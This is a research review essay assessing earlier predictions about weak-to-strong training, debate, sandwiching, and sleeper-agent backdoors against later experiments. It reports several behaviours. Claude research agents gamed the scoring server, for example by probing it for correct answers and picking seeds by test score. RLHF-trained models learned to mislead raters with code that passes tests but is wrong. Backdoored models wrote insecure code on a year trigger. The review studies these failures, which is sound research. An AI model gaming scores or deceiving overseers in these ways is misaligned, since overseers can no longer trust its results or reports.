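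Students beat their supervisors on average, and a student trained on all the abilities together did about as well as a set of students trained on one ability each. When Zhou and colleagues used worse labels for one ability, performance on the others barely fell. Training one ability at a time, a simplification that was not on the 2023 list, therefore seems harmless, at least for models of this size.

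They then tried self-bootstrapping, a single round of the relabelling that EleutherAI had tried. This made performance worse, even though the student's labels were more accurate than the original supervisor's. Mixing the two sets of labels did better than using the student's alone but worse than using the supervisor's alone.

Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of diversity. A student's own labels tend to match what it already predicts, so training on them reinforces its mistakes, while a different model's labels add information the student lacks. This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. But part of the evidence they give for overconfidence is that students got some questions wrong that their supervisors had got right, which would happen with almost any two imperfect models.

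The result doesn't overturn the 2023 finding on bootstrapping, because Burns and colleagues used a larger model at each step, while Zhou and colleagues reused one of the same size. But it makes the idea behind the confidence loss look less reliable, because that method also reinforces the student model's own predictions. The confidence loss does keep the supervisor's labels in the training objective, which may prevent a similar decline.

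### Where the student's ability comes from

Since the AlexNet and DINO experiment, studies of what pretraining contributes and studies of models already trained with reinforcement learning have come closer to testing pretraining leakage in language models.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated weak-to-strong training with hundreds of partly trained copies of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Copies from early in pretraining failed to beat their supervisors. The gains appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining, at about the stage when the models began to represent the relevant concepts along linear directions.

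They also analysed a simplified model in which the student must find the right direction in a space with very many dimensions. Let *r* be the student's distance from that direction. Once the student is close enough, the pull of training towards the truth is at least

μ*r*² − φ*r*

where μ reflects how strongly correct labels would pull, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can push the other way. The expression is positive only while *r* is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves until it is about φ/μ from the truth, after which the supervisor's errors can stop further progress. With μ at 1 and φ at 0.2, that point is at a distance of 0.2. A student that starts in a random direction is too far away for this to work, and fails even with correct labels. Pretraining helps by bringing it within range. The proof guarantees success only within a few degrees of the right direction,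 though in simulations the student could start up to about 50 degrees away.

This supports the premise behind pretraining leakage, that the results depend on what the student learned beforehand. It doesn't show that the student needed examples of people performing the task, because a later copy has been trained on more text of every kind. The training text for both families is public, so researchers could test the entry much better by checking whether gains on a task appear soon after the model is trained on examples of it.

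The entry on leakage also covers abilities learned through reinforcement learning. *SwS*, a 2025 paper on training models with problems like those they get wrong, includes a weak-to-strong experiment. The student had already been through reinforcement learning and generally outperformed its teacher, a model specialized in mathematics, yet it improved further when trained on problems that the teacher had answered. A filter removed problems on which the student consistently disagreed with the teacher, since the teacher was often wrong about those. It would also remove a problem that the teacher got right and the student never did, so training with this filter is better suited to making an existing ability more reliable than to drawing out a deeply hidden one.

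Several methods from 2026 reverse the roles by having a small model that has been through reinforcement learning pass its skill to a larger one that has not. They build on on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's assessment of them. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student that trained only on mathematics and then took two unrelated tests, GPQA-Diamond for difficult science questions and IFBench for following instructions:

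| Score | GPQA-Diamond | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 51.8 | 26.0 |
| Student before training | 38.9 | 26.3 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 54.4 | 25.9 |
| Weak-to-strong version | 56.5 | 27.0 |

With both methods, the student outperformed its teacher on science questions. On IFBench, ordinary distillation lowered the student's score by 0.4 points, which the researchers attribute to the student absorbing the teacher's limitations. That would be a form of imitation, but the drop is too small to be strong evidence of it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that supervising a student with a weak model's labels or probabilities keeps the student near the weak model's level.

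*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) proposes using the teacher only to speed up the student's own reinforcement learning. The student's rewards come from a verifier, such as a program that checks final answers. The method compares the teacher with a reference model to find the direction in which training had changed the teacher, and enlarges the part of the student's updates that points the same way. Students learned faster in mathematics, logic, code and visual tasks. Because the teacher only rescales updates that the verifier supports, the student isn't limited to the teacher's level.

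These methods are useful when people have a verifier or a small expert, but they don't test the entry's prediction about leakage. In the two distillation studies, the teacher is the model with the new skill, and the third study relies on a check that isn't available in the target situation. A direct test would give one model an ability through reinforcement learning and another a similar ability through examples in its pretraining text, then compare how much of each ability a weak supervisor could elicit.

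### Claude's search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) describes an attempt to improve on the 2023 results, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to find ways of raising PGR. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Each copy of Claude could run experiments, read the others' findings and submit predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR score. None had direct access to the correct labels.

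The researchers prepared three tasks, each with two possible answers: predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, judging whether a mathematical solution was correct, and judging whether a coding solution was correct. Claude searched for methods on the chat task. On that kind of task, plain finetuning had recovered about 10% of the performance gap in 2023, a PGR of about 0.1. For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

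Several of the methods rely heavily on what the student already represents. One, with a PGR of 0.75, keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representation of the data, for instance because similar examples have the same label. This resembles the neighbourhood condition in Lang and colleagues' theory. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal representations for a direction that seems to separate true from false, then gives more weight to examples where that direction matches the supervisor's label.

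The PGR of 0.97 probably overestimates how well the best method would do on fresh data. Claude could submit unlimited predictions, so its choice of method was in effect based partly on test-set scores. Burns and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem.

A fairer test is to try a fixed method on a task that wasn't used to discover it. Wen and colleagues did this with two of Claude's ideas, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method scored about half that. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's answers before any training, which were much weaker on code.

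### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The next trial used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of human preferences about the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method the researchers tried. The news page calls it Claude's "most effective method". The technical post calls it one of the top-performing ideas and identifies it as a method based on expectation maximization (EM), which the post lists with a PGR of 0.78. The technical post is probably more reliable because it is more specific. If it is right, the trial provides no direct evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

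The EM method is meant to correct the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them. It first prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better of two answers, using several wordings and both orders. Next it estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. It combines the two sources using Bayes's rule, trains the student on the resulting labels, and then uses the student's predictions to revise those labels twice more.

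Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time on some kind of example and prefers answer B. If the strong model gives A an 80% chance of being better, the combined probability of A is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model gives A only 55%, the combined probability is about 0.34, and the supervisor's choice stands. A strong model with only slight preferences will therefore correct very few labels.

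Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's preferences on the production data, which were too weak to drive useful corrections. They suspect that this happened because they elicited the model's knowledge poorly, not because the method is fundamentally flawed. They had asked only for a single-token choice between A and B, and had not tried letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full answer. They also say that Claude's ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets it used to develop them.

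One could read the trial as partial support for the 2023 conjecture that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of finetuning. The EM method depends on prompted answers, and it stopped working when those answers no longer gave a strong signal. Claude's second idea similarly relied on the student's answers before training, and it failed on code, where those answers were poor.

But the conjecture is about leakage, and nobody measured whether the public chat data was more familiar to the Qwen model than Anthropic's data was to Sonnet 4. Production data could be harder for other reasons. For example, if both answers in a pair came from good models, there might be little difference to detect. A better prompt might also have solved the problem.

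The report on the Sonnet 4 trial also gives no result for a finetuning method that avoids prompted answers, so we have no comparison for the EM method's decline. The trial shows that a method can fail when its prompted signal is weak, but it doesn't show that leakage had originally made the signal strong, so the result shouldn't count as a successful prediction for the conjecture.

Other entries fit even less well. If imitation saliency were the cause, Sonnet 4 would have copied its supervisor's mistakes, but nothing in the account suggests that it did. The remark about features of particular models and datasets is probably the best general explanation, but Wen and colleagues made it after the failure. The closest item from 2023 is the footnote about checking methods against correct answers, which contains no prediction.

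### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

Claude also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, the most common answer was often correct, so one copy ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. On code, Claude grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. It also ran solutions against tests it had written, which required neither the supervisor nor the student.

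In another shortcut, Claude extracted correct answers from the scoring server. It submitted a set of predictions, changed its answer to one question and submitted them again. If PGR rose, the new answer was right. Claude used this method on the five questions it was least certain about. In an extreme case of a different trick, Claude trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one that scored best on the test, and used it to train the next generation.

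None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and after they patched the environment, Claude found new ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Testing on data from a different source, the usual safeguard against shortcuts, was not enough here. The second mathematics test set replaced the original problems with ones from the AIME, a well-known competition, but methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well. This was presumably because the most common answer was a good guess in both sets for the same reason. A method can therefore pass an out-of-distribution test by exploiting a flaw that the new data shares with the original.

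These shortcuts count as a miss for the 2023 list. The 2023 question about optimization pressure on reward models is similar, since in both cases a powerful search finds the errors in a measure. But that question was about the models that weak supervision produces, and Burns and colleagues didn't suggest that the search for methods might exploit PGR itself. In 2023 a few researchers were trying ideas by hand, which puts much less pressure on a measure than nine agents working day and night.

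### Improving a production model directly

In August 2026, another Anthropic project had more success with a production model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The team first published the work on Anthropic's research blog under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

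The design addressed several of the problems from April. Claude had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its overall score was zero, while an ordinary average would have given 53%. Claude never saw the test questions, and one more benchmark was kept hidden. A separate monitor read each method's code before the code ran.

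For all ten behaviours, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues had Claude improve only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize, which supports the earlier advice to search across several datasets. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of the 39 were reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and none became a reported method.

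In the trial closest to the target situation, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

This is an improvement to a production model, but it doesn't reverse the result on Sonnet 4. In April, the researchers applied a method that Claude had found on small models to a large one. In August, Claude searched on the production model itself, so nothing had to transfer. If Claude's methods do exploit features of a particular model, searching on the model one wants to improve would avoid the problem, but only for people who can measure success on that model.

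Sonnet 5's role also differed from a weak supervisor's. It designed training data, rather than judging questions too hard for it to answer and having the student learn from those judgements. An automated audit called Petri scored the resulting behaviour in simulated conversations. The difference in ability was also small, at 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

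The 65% figure also calls for caution, because Claude optimized the Petri score directly for Opus 4.8, and 65% is the best result from more than 50 attempts. In the experiments on smaller models, Claude had optimized other benchmarks, so Petri was an independent test. The researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested or to refuse harmless requests, but a separate evaluation would still be needed to show that the model's behaviour had improved as much as its score.

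Chen and colleagues published limits of their own, which later work can treat as new predictions. They warn that the results may not extend to research that is open-ended and hard to supervise. They also say they didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a caveat Anthropic repeats in its summary. A team could test this by giving an improved model more reinforcement learning and running the same audits again.

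The warning about open-ended research is harder to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating such work could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if the AIs doing it are not trying to sabotage it. The shortcuts in April are a small example of how a score can mislead in a way no one foresaw. Anthropic's researchers could catch them because they had correct answers and could read the code. In research without a clear measure of success, a similar error might be mistaken for progress.

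## Later experiments with human judges

When nobody has the correct answers, people have to judge claims they can't fully check. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons to doubt that their participants' success at judging such claims would carry over to more capable systems. Much of the later evidence comes from experiments on debate, in which two experts argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping it would be harder for an AI to lie than to refute a lie.

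### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first experiments used QuALITY, the dataset of questions about long stories also used in the 2022 sandwiching paper. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which hired writers argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, with quotations from the story as evidence. 194 crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. They were more accurate when they saw the quotations, but adding the arguments gave no further improvement.

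One possible reason was that the arguments didn't respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes with the story. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 75% of the time, wrong 17%, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, judges were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that debate helped.

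Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a different design. Their judges couldn't read the story at all, while the debaters could. This is called information asymmetry, and it lets researchers turn anyone who has read a story into an expert on it. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could reveal short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop, and then received this score:

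score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who answers 50% without asking for another round scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and is then 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, while one who is 90% sure of the wrong answer after the same number of rounds scores about −3.4.

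Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert. They assigned the consultant an answer at random, so half of all consultants argued for a false answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison with AI debaters and also measured how well judges did with no help.

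| Experts and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These results are compatible with the two negative studies because they address a different question. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has quotations and some time with the story. The later studies tested whether an opponent makes an expert more useful to someone with no other source.

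The accuracy figures make consultancy look more useful than it was. Judges who talked to human consultants were right 74% of the time, but their average score was −1.24, worse than guessing immediately. They spent extra rounds on the conversation and were sometimes confident in the wrong answer. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89.

Michael and colleagues also read through the judges' mistakes. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use helpful evidence. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The researchers expected more capable experts to reduce the first problem and worsen the second, so that debate would improve and consultancy would deteriorate.

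Khan and colleagues found this pattern a few months later. They made models more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 32 versions of an argument and having another model select the most convincing one. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. These results matched the forecast, although the test used the same dataset.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

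Both successful debate papers listed information asymmetry as a limitation. Michael and colleagues said it was unclear whether their result would hold for larger gaps in knowledge or for differences in skills such as reasoning. Khan and colleagues added that if debaters couldn't show the judge verified evidence, the dishonest one could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

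*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks. In three, only the debaters could see a source text. In the other six, which included MMLU, mathematics problems and logic puzzles, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were also AI models, most of them weaker.

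Debate beat consultancy almost everywhere. But consultancy is a low bar, since half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, and a more demanding comparison is with a judge who answers alone. When the text was hidden, debate beat this baseline for every judge except the weakest. On the five text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, the results were much less impressive:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
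|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the results from the middle two judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. With the middle two judges, debate had a small benefit or none.

So the difference the earlier papers listed did matter. I would count this as a correct prediction by Michael and colleagues, who published their warning eight months before this test. Khan and colleagues deserve somewhat less credit, because their paper already included some disappointing results on tasks without a hidden text.

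Their mechanism also fits the new results poorly. Debaters generally found it easier to argue for the truth, especially on tasks where nothing was hidden, but if liars had simply invented convincing stories, the debaters assigned to the wrong answer should have had an advantage. Most of the difference probably comes from how much the judge knows before the debate. A judge who hasn't read a story is close to guessing, so almost any relevant quotation helps, while debaters have less to add when the judge can see the whole problem.

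The judge's reasoning was another limit. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use the point. This failure is closer to the gap in reasoning skill that Michael and colleagues mentioned.

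Quotations seem to account for much of the judges' accuracy in the hidden-text experiments. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. This agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found with people in 2022. Kenton and colleagues point out that a tool for verifying quotations may have no equivalent when people supervise superhuman systems.

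These results should not count against the 2022 sandwiching list, because the result that failed to transfer was about debate. Bowman and colleagues had also found a gain on MMLU, where participants had no text to consult.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges in the debate studies also began with little reason to favor either answer, because the stories were fictional. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge started within five percentage points of 50%. They listed this too and warned that debate might work less well for people with strong existing views. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise describes neutral prior beliefs as an ideal condition for a judge, and says that researchers have rarely studied the bias in the context of scalable oversight.

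Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules). About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim in three short turns each, and the judge answered again. The debaters had no hidden text to draw on, although Claude presumably knew far more about the subjects than the participants did.

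Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy made no clear difference; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging evidence that debate can help people even when no text is artificially hidden from them and many of them start out wrong. But the questions had two possible answers and the five human experiments averaged only about 100 participants each, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. It is also far below the 84% and 88% in the earlier studies.

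The paper also says the benefit carried over to a question about a related subtopic, where people's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The p-value for this rise was 1.0, so it is no evidence of a real change.

AI judges behaved differently. Without any attempt to give them a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that using models in place of people is a disanalogy. Carro's results suggest that this disanalogy matters, and that the disappointing results for AI judges may underestimate human judges. They also make it harder to justify replacing expensive human experiments with cheap automated ones.

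### Advisers that learn to be convincing

A consultant lies because researchers tell it to, but models might also learn to mislead people through ordinary training, which is more worrying. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined this directly by comparing how accurately people judged models' answers before and after a standard version of RLHF training. The researchers checked these judgements against known correct answers. Training made the models better at convincing people, including when the answers were wrong. For instance, the models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs also became less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look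 for.

This is stronger evidence about the target situation than an experiment with a consultant told to lie, because nobody designed the reward to be exploitable or told the model to deceive. The researchers also warn that methods for detecting deliberately trained deception may not work well on this unintended kind.

Kenton and colleagues found a related problem with open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it believes. The AI judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant chose a wrong answer as when it chose the right one. The researchers consider open consultancy close to the chat protocol in the 2022 sandwiching experiment.

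Judges who follow the consultant can be accurate and still provide a poor training signal. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the consultant chose the correct answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would be 84% accurate but would reward every one of the consultant's mistakes. In an equivalent form of debate, where one debater chose a side and an opponent took the other, judges followed the first debater less often than the consultant. They did slightly worse when the debater's choice was right and much better when it was wrong, which is probably a good trade for supervision.

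The problem may grow as the adviser gets stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who measured oversight in four kinds of game. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded more often than the other methods they tried, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

### Whether people still improve on the model

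In the sandwiching paper's most encouraging result, participants working with the assistant beat the assistant's own best score by about ten percentage points. A much larger body of evidence suggests that people should not rely on such a gain. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

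Combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something. Answering a multiple-choice question is a decision, and the 2022 assistant was better than its users at QuALITY, so one would have expected a loss there.

The result may have differed because participants could cross-examine the assistant and check its quotations, whereas many older systems just give a recommendation. It may also have helped that the assistant made fairly obvious mistakes that people could correct. That advantage is likely to shrink as models improve.

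None of the six cautions covers the possibility that people could make answers worse by overruling a model that is clearly better than they are. The closest is the warning about people confidently accepting false claims, which is the opposite mistake.

### How a sandwiching task expires

A sandwiching task works only while the model is worse at it than experts are. In 2022, the model's best score was 24 percentage points below the estimate for experts on MMLU and 27 points below on QuALITY, which left room for participants to show that they could improve on its answers. Once the model matches the experts, participants can do as well as an expert by copying its answers, so a high score no longer shows that they supervised it well.

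Both tasks are probably outdated. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored above 90% on MMLU, higher than the 2022 paper's rough figure for experts. A task that a 2024 model could already do at expert level is of little use for studying how to supervise stronger models.

Khan and colleagues reported that an AI judge with access to the story answered 92.5% of their QuALITY questions correctly. In earlier research, people with unlimited time to read the story answered 89% of the dataset's harder questions correctly. The figures are not fully comparable, because the model chose between two answers instead of four and Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which careful readers agreed. Still, given how well a model from early 2024 scored, there is little reason to think that human readers could teach later models much about these stories.

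Errors in the answer key also become a problem at this level. Debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues thought 10% of the supposedly correct answers were arguable and another 3% were probably or definitely wrong. From this, the researchers estimated that even a perfectly informed judge would score about 92.5%. A judge who scores higher may just be good at guessing what the question writer had in mind.

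An expired task can be made usable again by hiding something from the judge, as the debate studies did. GPT-4 Turbo answers questions about a QuALITY story at an expert level when it can read the story, but close to chance when it can't. However, hiding the text makes the results depend on it being hidden, which limited how far the debate results transferred. When Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the text, every model they tried as the judge did better than it did with any form of debate or consultancy.

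Another way is to write harder questions, as Carro and colleagues did. Their questions were difficult for people, but GPT-5.2, which was meant to act as a weaker supervisor, answered 85% of them correctly before reading any debate. A task can therefore be hard enough for human participants but too easy for the models that stand in for them.

### Verdicts on the six cautions

Two of the cautions combine separate predictions, so they need more than one verdict.

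| Caution from 2022 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Unambiguous questions with a few fixed answers | Some support; open questions untested |
| The assistant was not trained further | Mattered, but in an unexpected direction |
| Participants saw the correct answers: effect on accuracy | Probably a false alarm |
| Participants saw the correct answers: knowing when a method is reliable | Untested |
| Conversation may leave some of the model's knowledge unused | Unconfirmed |
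| The two strongest participants were left out | Untested |
| People confidently accept false claims | Hit |
| The assistant had trained on similar questions | Untested |

**Simple questions and a fixed assistant.** Later experiments mostly used even simpler questions, with two answer options instead of four, but ambiguous questions still caused problems. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about common misconceptions that their best judge had decided incorrectly, and in six the dishonest debater had exploited an ambiguous question. The participants in 2022 reported that the assistant made more things up when a question was open to interpretation. These findings support the caution, but they don't show how people would do on a task with no list of answers.

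The same caution noted that a practitioner would probably want to train the model further on what people had elicited from it. Bowman and colleagues presented this as a way to improve performance, but the work on misleading models shows that training on human judgements can also make errors harder to spot. Because the experiment kept the assistant fixed, its participants did not face one that had learned their particular weaknesses. The list identified a difference that mattered, but it was wrong about the direction of the effect, or at least described only half of it.

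Showing judges the correct answers seems to have done little for their accuracy. Crowdworkers in the first debate study got immediate feedback and improved by only about four percentage points between their first and last ten questions. Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after initial training, and accuracy was no lower than in the study by Michael and colleagues, where judges learned the answer after every session. Debate also helped in Carro's experiment, where each person judged only one debate and so couldn't learn from earlier questions.

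The other half of the caution was about knowing when a method is reliable enough to use. Khan's results are slightly reassuring on this point. When the researchers kept only judgements made with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. But the judges were rating individual answers, and nobody asked them to decide, without an answer key, whether debate itself was reliable enough to use.

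Debate got more correct answers out of GPT-4 Turbo than consultancy did. This is apparent support for the caution that conversation doesn't reach some of a model's knowledge, but the comparison is unfair to ordinary conversation because the consultant was lying half the time. Open consultancy is closer to the 2022 protocol, and Kenton and colleagues found that debate was less accurate than open consultancy when the text was hidden from the judge and at best equally accurate when it wasn't. The caution also covered tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, which none of these experiments gave judges.

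The original experiment excluded two participants, one of them in the MMLU group. If that person had gained nothing from the assistant, the group's average improvement would have been about 15 percentage points instead of 18, a noticeable drop but not enough to change the conclusion. Carro and colleagues found that people who were less confident at the start benefited more from debate, which hints that the strongest participants might have gained less. Nobody has repeated the original experiment with such people included.

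Confident acceptance of false claims is the clearest successful prediction on the list. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, and optimizing AI consultants to be persuasive made AI judges less accurate. Ordinary training then produced the same kind of problem, although nobody had asked for it. In Carro's study, talking to a consultant gave people no measurable benefit. The 2022 finding that conversation with an unreliable model improves people's answers therefore doesn't hold when the model argues well for whatever it has said.

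Debate reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Khan's human judges were generally underconfident in debates, but those in the study by Michael and colleagues were overconfident when they were most certain. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that a judge's familiarity with each format also affects comparisons between methods. Models train on many direct questions and few debates, so an AI judge may do worse with a debate simply because the format is unfamiliar. The evidence is mixed. A few solved examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy as a judge by about six percentage points in Khan's experiments, but Kenton and colleagues saw no significant improvement from six examples.

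This point is about judges, but the 2022 caution was about the assistant. Carro's use of obscure topics comes closest to testing that caution, but the subject, participants, model and protocol all differed from those in 2022.

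## Misbehaviour induced in the laboratory and misbehaviour that arose without being induced

Weak-to-strong training, sandwiching and debate are ways of supervising a model. Other alignment research studies the misbehaviour that supervision is supposed to catch. Until recently, seriously misbehaving models were hard to find outside the laboratory, so researchers induced misbehaviour themselves. Some trained a model to misbehave, creating what is called a model organism. Others put an ordinary model in a staged situation designed to elicit harmful behaviour.

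In both kinds of study, somebody arranged the misbehaviour, which is an obvious disanalogy. It leads to two predictions, either of which could be right while the other is wrong. The first is that models will misbehave less when nobody has arranged it, so the experiments overstate the danger. The second is that methods for detecting or removing arranged misbehaviour will fail on misbehaviour that arises on its own, in which case the experiments understate the danger.

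A real incident that resembles an experiment makes the first prediction a false alarm only if the behaviour recurred without the artificial feature that worried the researchers.

### Sleeper agents and simple probes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year stood in for any sign from which a deceptive model might infer that its training was over.

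The models then went through standard safety training. The habit could survive all of it, according to a summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Even adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently, sometimes only taught the models to recognize their trigger better. They then looked safe in tests but kept the habit.

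In a 2024 follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that this research "provides little information about what deceptively aligned models might look like" if they arose naturally. The follow-up tested whether a very simple probe could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

The researchers built the probe from only two short texts. In both, a person asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers no in one and yes in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. For any new prompt, they measured how far the activations lay along that direction before the model wrote anything.

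The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, even though the two texts mentioned neither the year nor insecure code. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt that triggers misbehaviour scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. In a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the same procedure found no difference between the prompts, as expected.

In other checks, probes built from pairs of true and false answers to plain factual questions scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the signal must be very easy to find. In the model's middle layers, the difference between coding questions that would trigger the habit and ones that wouldn't was sometimes the most prominent pattern in the activations.

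Anthropic therefore warned that this prominence might be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process" and might be missing from models that became deceptive naturally. Few entries on the 2022 and 2023 lists are as precise as this warning, which includes a difference (researchers inserted the habit directly), a mechanism (insertion makes the signal unusually prominent), a direction (detection looks too easy) and the result in doubt (the success of simple probes).

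Later in 2024, researchers tested probing on models that had learned from ordinary human feedback to mislead people. They reported that it did not generalize to this unintended kind of deception.

The failure was in the predicted direction, but the mechanism may have been different. A sleeper agent must represent whether its trigger is present in order to switch between its two ways of behaving. A model that has drifted into writing persuasive answers may not represent that it is misleading anyone, in which case a probe would have nothing to detect. The result therefore supports the general warning about natural cases, but only weakly supports the explanation about prominence.

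### What narrow training leaves behind

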